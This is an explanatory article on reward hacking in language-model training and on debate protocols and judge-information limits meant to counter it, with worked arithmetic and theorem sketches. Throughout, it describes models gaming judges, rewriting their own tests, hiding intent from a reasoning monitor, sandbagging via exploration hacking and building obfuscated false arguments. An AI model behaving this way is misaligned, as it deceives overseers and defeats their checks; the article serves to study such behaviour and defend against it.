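# Debate and limits on what the judge sees as defences against reward hacking

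## How training against a judge selects for whatever the judge rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system trained to raise a score learns ways of raising it that do not help with the task or even harm it. Large language models are prone to it because much of their training depends on scores from human raters or other models, and both make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit. Two families of defences aim to prevent such exploits from being rewarded. Debate adds an opponent and rewards it for exposing flaws in the model's answer. Information-flow control restricts the facts, texts and later results that may influence the score.

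### The score as a proxy

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a score, and an algorithm changes the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual sources of the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acts as the judge. Where a program can check the result, by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the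 known answer, developers need neither a reward model nor an AI judge.

Programs check only part of what people want, though. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their Google DeepMind team's paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent whose code should be maintainable as well as pass tests. They add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than people can read in time. They therefore expect developers to use each generation of models to score the next. They worry that convincing such a judge is often easier than solving the task.

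Whatever its source, the score that training raises is only a proxy for the quality the designers want, which isn't measured directly. Wang and colleagues stress that very different answers can earn the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may look alike to the judge. Human raters, for instance, tend to take length as a sign of thoroughness, so a reward model fitted to their choices favours longer answers, and the policy learns to pad. Wang and colleagues argue that sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and explanations that the policy composes after the fact arise in a similar way. An agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them to raise its score.

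Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms of equal worth. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which is twice as much useful work. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are very rare in general.

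OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two thirds of the mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses. OpenAI audited its training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not call this reward hacking, but it fits the definition because using these words raised the score without adding anything that anyone had wanted.

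### Selection pressure as a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the mechanism in a form that allows exact calculation. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal solution to that problem multiplies the starting probability p₀(y) of each answer y by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y):

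p_β(y) = p₀(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here β measures how hard training pushes, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take any feature x of an answer, such as its length, or a 1 for "agrees with the user" and a 0 otherwise. Its average under the new policy is E[x·exp(βr)] / E[exp(βr)], with both expectations over the starting policy. Differentiating this quotient with respect to β gives

d/dβ E_β[x] = E_β[x r] − E_β[x] · E_β[r] = Cov_β(x, r)

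The selection pressure on a feature is its covariance with the reward. If each answer either has the feature or lacks it, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between answers with the feature and answers without it, where p is the feature's frequency. The pressure therefore depends on both the score gap and how much the policy's answers vary in whether they have the feature.

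Suppose that a policy's answers to a question are correct 10% of the time and assured in tone 50% of the time, independently, and that the judge's score is 1 × correct + 0.5 × assured. The score's covariance with correctness is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, and its covariance with assured tone is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Training therefore selects more strongly for tone at first, even though tone has half the weight, because the policy's answers vary much more in tone than in correctness.

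| Judge's score | Pressure on correctness | Pressure on assured tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × correct + 0.5 × assured | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| Tone hidden: 1 × correct | 0.09 | 0 |
| Critic halves what tone earns: 1 × correct + 0.25 × assured | 0.09 | 0.0625 |

Both defences make the judge reward correctness more than tone. Hiding tone from the judge means training puts no pressure on it. A critic, a debater who gains when the judge rejects the answer, leaves tone visible but reduces the reward it earns, perhaps by pointing out that a confident sentence has no support.

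Two assumptions behind this arithmetic are fragile. The first is that tone and correctness are independent, which is the only reason hiding tone brings its covariance with the score to 0. If 80% of the correct answers were assured, against 50% of answers overall, tone would still have a covariance of 0.03 with a score that ignores it. This effect can be large. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, but included another person's suggestion in each prompt. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The second assumption is that criticism doesn't lower the judge's score for correct answers. If the critic also persuaded the judge to lower that score from 1 to below about 0.69,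 tone would again have a larger covariance with the score than correctness does.

Covariances also change as training proceeds. In the example with no defence, the variance of correctness grows as correct answers become more common, and from β ≈ 0.4 correctness rises faster than assured tone. By β = 2 the policy is right 45% of the time and assured 73% of the time. This gain in correctness depends on the policy solving each question some of the time. If the initial 10% came instead from always solving one question in ten and never solving the other nine, correctness would not vary among the answers to any one question. Training would then put no pressure on correctness, while the pressure on tone would still be 0.125.

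Lessons about form that a policy learns from a judge also transfer to new questions better than lessons about facts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain. Training with graders that had the correct answers improved about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, whereas length does not depend on the question.

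### What makes a feature hard to game

A judge has to respond to some features of the policy's output. A feature is hard to game if the policy cannot easily display it without also having the quality the designers want, which depends on both the policy and the judge. Any fluent model can fake an assured tone. A weak policy will struggle to fake a worked solution to an olympiad problem when the judge is strong, because the judge will detect the errors, but a strong policy may easily get a flawed solution past a weak judge.

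Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a small model on mathematics against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the other in only one.

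The original policy wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so Lyu and colleagues taught it the patterns in an earlier round of training. Their result therefore predicts which loophole a policy finds first when several are available, but is weaker evidence of how often a policy would find one without that training. They also saw exploitation only on hard problems. The covariance partly explains this, because most honest answers to an easy problem already earn the reward, so an accepted trick gains little over them. On a hard problem, the trick may be the only answer in its batch that earns any reward.

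### What a judge may see

If some features are easy to game, designers can try to keep them from the judge. Information-flow control works on a handful of channels:

- The answer itself, such as a final number or a finished program.
- The explanation that comes with it, which can help a judge find an error and also gives the policy room to persuade.
- The policy's private reasoning, the text it writes before its visible answer. Wang and colleagues recount an experiment in which a monitor reading this text caught reward hacking in coding tasks, until training against the monitor taught the models to hide their intent.
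- Later results, such as whether the code ran or whether a user was still satisfied a month on.
- Surface features: length, formatting, tone.
- An opponent's remarks, and any reply to them.

Debate and information limits overlap because every debate protocol must specify what the judge reads. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show the judge the question, the solution, the critique and, in one version, a rebuttal. They withhold both debaters' private reasoning and ask the judge to decide only whether the final answer is correct.

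### How experiments detect hacking

Reward is supposed to rise during training, so a rise alone doesn't show whether the policy is getting better at the task or hacking the judge. To tell the difference, experimenters need ground truth, an independently known correct answer that plays no part in the reward, which is why Kenton and colleagues use competition-style mathematics. They track the policy's accuracy and the judge's agreement with ground truth. They measure agreement with a correlation that is 1 when every verdict is right and around 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. If the reward rises while accuracy or agreement falls, the policy is hacking the judge, as happened in their runs without an opponent.

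Optimising against a judge can go wrong without lowering accuracy, although a fall in accuracy is enough to show that it has. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a trick can raise the score without changing quality. In one production system, a revised prompt that copied vocabulary the judge favoured raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system did not identify defects any more precisely. Averages can also hide damage. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, a strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy then refused 98% of the questions of this kind that it had previously been able to answer, yet its overall accuracy and refusal rate were similar to those of a policy trained with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random.

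### Consultancy as the baseline for debate

An experiment on debate also needs a baseline. A judge working alone is too easy to beat, because debate lets the judge read the work of stronger models, which might help even without an opponent. In consultancy, one model argues for its answer before the same judge, so only the opponent is missing. If debate does better than consultancy, that is evidence that the opponent helps. The equivalent in training is to reward a single policy directly with the judge's verdict on its solution, as Kenton and colleagues do.

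Researchers run consultancy in two ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns the consultant one of two opposing statements to defend over three rounds, while the judge asks questions. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the consultant defend whatever answer it reached, which is closer to how people use models. With one pair of models in this open version, the judge agreed with the consultant every time, so its 60.8% accuracy only reflected how often the consultant was right. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

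Whether debate beats consultancy can also depend on how much the consultant is allowed to say. On mathematics with one pair of OpenAI's open models, Elasky and colleagues' judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a full consultancy, but 0.750 when it read only the consultant's solution, with no further argument.

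## The 2018 proposal to train AI systems by debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. For some tasks, such as grasping a block, a person can demonstrate what they want. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip with a robot's joints but can see whether the robot has done one. For other tasks, a person cannot judge the result either, because its flaws are too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first model has to be able to reply. In the proposal, the models continue this exchange until they reach a point that a person can settle.

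### The game

The simplest version has two debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training makes each debater more likely to win.

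Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither debater has to defend an answer it believes to be false.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what anyone could say about Alaska or Bali. The paper compares debate to a game of Go, where a novice can't tell whether an opening move is good but can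 count the score after two strong players have played on from it.

The debaters learn by self-play, which had recently produced the strongest programs for Go and chess. One model plays both sides, and reinforcement learning makes the winning side's statements more likely. As the model gets better at attacking answers, it has to defend its own against stronger attacks.

Debate in this sense is a training method, though people also stage debates between finished models to help them decide a question. After this kind of training, the developers don't need to run the debate and can stop at step 2, taking the model's opening answer. They hope that a model whose answers a capable opponent has challenged throughout training will have learned to give answers that withstand criticism.

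People couldn't read every debate in a large training run, so Irving and colleagues propose having them judge some debates and training a reward model to predict their verdicts on the rest. They expect a reward model weaker than the debaters to be good enough, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The reward model would therefore judge most debates, and the debaters could learn to exploit it as they could any other reward model.

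### How a debate narrows to one checkable claim

For example, the list 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8, 6 adds up to 64, but Alice claims that the total is 70. The judge can add two numbers and look up one entry in the list, but has no time to add all eight. Whenever Bob, the critic, disputes a claim, the rules require Alice to split it into two partial sums, and the judge checks that they add up to the claim.

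| Alice's claim | Her two parts | True values | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers add up to 70 | 33 + 37 | 33 + 31 | 37 |
| The last four add up to 37 | 17 + 20 | 17 + 14 | 20 |
| The last two add up to 20 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 6 | 12 |
| The last number is 12 | none | 6 | |

After three splits, the judge looks at the last number, finds a 6 and rules for Bob. Alice had no better way to split. Two correct parts would add up to 64, so a false total always has at least one false part, and the same holds at every later split. She could have spread the error across both parts by claiming 36 and 34, but then Bob could have disputed either. If she had said 64 and split it correctly, any number Bob disputed would have been right.

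The number of splits grows slowly with the length of the list, and a list of about a million numbers needs only 20. So few checks are enough because Bob chooses which half to examine. If Alice misstates one number in a list of eight, a judge who picks halves at random will reach it one time in eight, and in a list of a million, about one time in a million. A critic who knows that the total is wrong but not which half contains the error would do no better.

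The judge also has to accept the unfamiliar rule that refuting one argument is enough to win. Bob wins because of one wrong number, although he never shows that the total is 64. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters, by contrast, normally lose points for leaving arguments unanswered. They think human judges may need explicit instruction on this rule, since a judge could still be swayed by an emotionally convincing point after seeing the debater mislead them on another.

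### Why honesty should win

Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The argument from there to honest models has five premises:

1. A false answer, or the case for it, has a flaw that a debater can isolate.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The opponent can show the flaw in terms that the judge can check.
4. Both debaters play to win.
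5. Training brings them to an equilibrium, where neither could win more often by changing only its own strategy.

If all five hold, a debater who lies should expect to lose, and training will favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves.

Premise 1 is safe for sums, but less safe when an answer rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues propose that Alice summarise the evidence and state her confidence in each point. Bob could challenge any part of the summary, but he could attack a weak point only if Alice had overstated her confidence in it. They say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that they don't know whether it works in general. They have no answer for processes that involve chance. If Alice predicts that a fair coin will land heads a hundred times in a row, Bob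 can't point to any single toss that is impossible. Similarly, in a long simulation, she could choose a plausible outcome for every random event and still reach an absurdly improbable result.

In defence of premise 2, Irving and colleagues point out that self-play matches a model against its equal. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to a statement. This would make a deliberate lie trivial to detect, though perhaps still hard to refute. But equal strength doesn't help with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that people debating physics problems could construct false arguments with such flaws, even though both sides knew the arguments were wrong. This is the most serious objection to the 2018 argument, because Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, helped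 to establish it and the original game has no way to deal with it.

Premise 3 depends on the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's single line of argument may not change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues reply that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They don't know whether people are above that threshold. In case they aren't, Irving and colleagues suggest letting several judges vote, giving more weight to the better judges, or training them. It may also be enough to know which questions people judge badly. On those questions, and on any too hard for the debaters, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that claim.

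The judge may also not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference. Both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. If one debater then denies that the free functor is unique, a judge who has never heard of functors can still see the contradiction. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and they say that whether real people can judge such exchanges is an empirical question.

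A deeper worry is that every honest argument might have a convincing false reply. The last speaker would then win, and *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that a human judge could not tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The 2018 paper offers a way to detect this problem, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate has not worked.

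The zero-sum game supports premise 4 because the debaters have nothing to gain by cooperating, but a very capable model might hack the software so that it records both sides as winners. Irving and colleagues reply that the other debater could win by reporting the attempt, which assumes that the other debater wants to win. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote. They worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a model might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. One check they propose is to keep training Bob against a fixed version of Alice. If her reward barely falls, that is evidence that she wasn't holding back. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking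 reliably.

On premise 5, Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Once both debaters have learned to be honest, they may forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles. The first AlphaGo program needed such a pool and its successors did not, but no theory explained why self-play stabilised in Go. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), states that debate is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements.

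Real training would stop short of an exact equilibrium. The 2018 paper expresses the hope that debaters close to equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and calls this "far from a solid argument". *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning each debater's best choice whatever the other does. An honest debater therefore doesn't have to adapt to a particular liar, although training still has to find the honest strategy.

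### What the complexity result means

Irving and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about idealised debates. The theorem uses complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them.

P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in 2003. Anyone with the map data can add up the distances and confirm that a trip of 855,597 units exists. Researchers needed the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer to show that no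 shorter trip exists, and they finished in 2004.

PSPACE contains the questions that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A polynomial limit on memory allows far more computation than a polynomial limit on time, because a program can reuse memory but not time, as BLOG@CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* notes. A program that counts the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ by testing each number needs to store little more than the current number and the count so far, but it would need about 10³⁰ tests. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Computer scientists generally expect the three classes to differ, but as of late 2026 nobody had proved that P and NP differ.

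The theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns a verdict. What such a judge can decide depends on who speaks:

| Who speaks | Alice's claim holds if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) accepts | P |
| Alice | for some x, H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | for some x and every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
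| Both, in polynomially many turns | for some x₁, every x₂, some x₃ and so on, H accepts | PSPACE |

The second row covers a policy that explains its answer to a judge with no opponent. The judge can confirm a claim only if some explanation short enough to check proves it. An opponent helps with the Swedish route. Alice names a route and claims it is the shortest, Bob wins if he can name a shorter one, and the judge only has to compare two lengths. With perfect play Alice must name the shortest route, so the judge learns it without repeating the 85 years of processing. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE.

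The reason is the same halving as in the eight-number example. A program with little memory may still run for 2ⁿ steps. Alice states its result and the contents of its memory at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, at least one half of the run she describes is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong half. After n rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. The memory has to be small enough for Alice to write out its contents in a statement. A debate about how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 such rounds, after which the judge tests whether one number is prime.

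The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is slow but never makes a mistake. It also lets the designers choose a different judging program for each problem, which they can't do with a human judge. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy and don't expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. On that view, nearly all of the advantage over hearing one debater with no opponent depends on debaters that nobody could build.

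The theorem also doesn't measure how much the judge has to read, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count in bits in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, that gate's output and its two inputs. This takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 23 bits for a million gates. They prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The result is encouraging about how much human time debate needs, but it still assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who reads those few bits correctly.

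### What an opponent does to a reward hack

When a policy trains directly against a judge, a trick earns reward whenever it fools the judge, whereas in debate it must also survive an opponent rewarded for exposing it. How good the opponent has to be depends on how often honest work earns the reward. Suppose that on a hard problem an honest attempt earns the reward 10% of the time, while a fabricated proof gets past the judge 60% of the time. If the opponent exposes a fraction c of the fabrications that would have fooled the judge, fabrications earn the reward at a rate of 0.6 × (1 − c). Honest work then earns more only if c exceeds about 83%. If the opponent also persuaded the judge to reject half the correct answers, c would have to exceed about 92%. Tricks gain little on easy problems, so debate has to work best on hard ones, where flaws are usually hardest to find.

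A fixed judge will keep accepting the same trick, but a critic in training has more to gain from exposing a trick the more often the policy uses it. This helps only if the judge changes the verdict once the critic has explained the trick. For example, a judge who still prefers long answers after hearing that they are padded will keep rewarding padding.

The critic, too, earns its reward from the judge's verdict, whether or not the flaw it describes is real. Irving and colleagues admit that training very capable models to be convincing sounds dangerous, but note that reinforcement learning without an opponent carries the same risk. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but a judge can't independently recognise honesty, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. This is a good reason to keep the debaters opposed, but it doesn't show that the honest one will win.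 In 2018 the evidence on that was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits and some informal games between people.

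## Arguments too long to check, and debate protocols built to handle them

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments with human debaters, the dishonest side kept finding ways to cheat, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. For instance, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim that it meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, in which the software saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy was saved before the debate turned to a particular part of the argument, so it can't adapt its answer to that part. But no rule change stopped a dishonest debater from giving a long argument with an error that neither side could locate. The researchers described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020 and had no solution.

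### One false step in a hundred

In the example of the eight numbers, Bob won because he could add up each half of the list and see which total was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice defends a false answer with a hundred-step argument that needs every step to be true, and exactly one step is false. Bob knows her answer is wrong because he worked out the right one a different way, but every step looks plausible to him, so he has to guess which one is false. If the judge can check only one step, Bob has a 1% chance of picking the false one. With five checks he has a 5% chance, so Alice wins 19 debates out of 20.

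The judge can't take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere in Alice's argument, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a hundred true steps. Five random checks will find no error if all hundred steps are true, but they will also find none 95% of the time if one step is false. A judge who started out thinking these two cases equally likely should therefore be only 51% confident that the argument is sound after five checks find no error.

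Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, fast tests can determine whether a number is prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to factor certain very large numbers, such as RSA-2048. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob can run a test and learn that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work on a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing, so his failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that the number is prime.

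They found no such giveaway in their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long, and debaters needed around 30 steps to set out even half of one. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

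A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and then repeats the process with more claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, but the debater may have no idea which ones are false. A policy could therefore learn to argue this way without intending to deceive, because long arguments with hidden errors earn reward.

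Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably have exposed a bad one. This requires the argument to be either short or robust enough to survive several false steps. If it would take 20 false steps to overturn the conclusion of a 100-step argument, five random checks have a 68% chance of hitting at least one of them. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this short or this robust. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer yet be unable to write a case for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

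### Doubly-efficient debate

Obfuscation works because making a false argument can take far less computation than refuting it. The 2018 theorem avoided this problem because it assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. The difference matters in training because the two debaters are usually copies of one model. If honesty takes far more computation than lying, neither copy can do enough computation to argue honestly, and training rewards lying.

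Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore set two requirements. The honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of questions put to people should stay the same however long the computation is. The debate concerns a task that someone can write down as a procedure, in which some steps call for human judgement. In its basic form it works like this:

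1. Alice carries out the whole procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob goes through her record and points to a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it needs human judgement.

If Alice's result is false, at least one step in her record is wrong. Each step is small, so Bob can find the error by redoing the steps one at a time. Alice can no longer hide an error inside a large claim such as "there are no factors below X". To defend that claim about RSA-2048 by trial division, she would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform. For a legal contract, people would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

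The 2024 version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* shows that the honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. The result also covers procedures that involve chance, a case the 2018 paper left unsolved. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extended it to people whose judgements vary from one occasion to the next, and formalised the main theorem for that case in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on interactive proofs, studies protocols for the same kind of procedure with a single prover and no opponent.

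However, Alice has to write out the entire argument, down to steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to making a programmer document every piece of a program so fully that any objection a reviewer might raise already has an answer. The debaters can no longer skip everything they agree on, which was the main attraction of the 2018 game. The method also doesn't help with answers that a model reaches by intuition and can't turn into a procedure.

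### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting large claims into smaller ones, but Bob, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the error. If one of a hundred steps is false, he can give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The software draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
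2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into a few subclaims. A fixed rule determines what their truth or falsity implies for the claim.
4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The software draws one combination and applies the rule.
5. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
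6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. The rounds count down from d to 0, and her reward in round k is

rᵏ · a · (m − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice's prediction a is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The result m is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. In the last round, m is the judge's verdict. The factor r is below 1, so later rounds count for more. The judge's verdict has full weight, and the reward for the opening answer is r^(d+1). Before the judge rules, the software asks Alice for the underlying evidence again without showing her the debate, so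 she can't tailor it to the dispute.

The designers set r to 1/ρ, where ρ measures the stability of Alice's argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. Suppose that Alice correctly claims that most of three drug trials succeeded, and in fact all three did. To overturn the majority, Bob has to make two trials fail at once. Even if he is certain that some pair failed, and thinks each pair equally likely, he is wrong about each trial with a probability of only two thirds, so ρ is 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5. With one round of subclaims before the judge's verdict, the opening reward has a weight of 0.44, the check on Bob's consistency 0.67, and the verdict 1. If Alice always says "too low", her average rewards are:

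| What Bob does | Opening | Consistency | Verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim and every trial probability 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Opens at 0.1, then gives every trial 1 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Opens at 0.1, then keeps to his story by giving every trial 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Bob saves 0.40 on the opening reward by lying but then loses 0.60, either when he contradicts himself or when the judge rules, so his best choice is to tell the truth.

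### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, if she is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her arguments are obfuscated or unstable. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

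The theorem about training assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it. At an equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, as long as her arguments are stable and she knows the subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, each requirement may fail on only about one question in 25,600.

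Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth. The proof constructs such a Bob by starting with uniform guesses. If any test built from Alice's own abilities shows that the guesses are wrong on average, the procedure corrects them accordingly, and it repeats this until no such test is left. This takes few corrections, so the finished Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. However, each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure. The proof therefore shows only that a good Bob exists, and training still has to find him. The bound on his computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

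Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced the protocol to a wider audience. In the discussion below it, Irving added that Alice and Bob must be similar models, because a much stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't defend against.

### When the argument is unstable

Now suppose that Alice's claim holds only if all three trials succeeded, and that they did. A single failure would overturn the claim, so ρ is 3, but the payoffs are still set for 1.5. Bob opens at 0.1 again and says there is a 0.9 probability that exactly one trial failed. That lowers his estimate for each trial only to 0.7, so he loses only 0.30 when the judge rules. Alice ends up with 0.34, less than the 0.44 that an honest Bob would have given her, and Bob now gains by lying.

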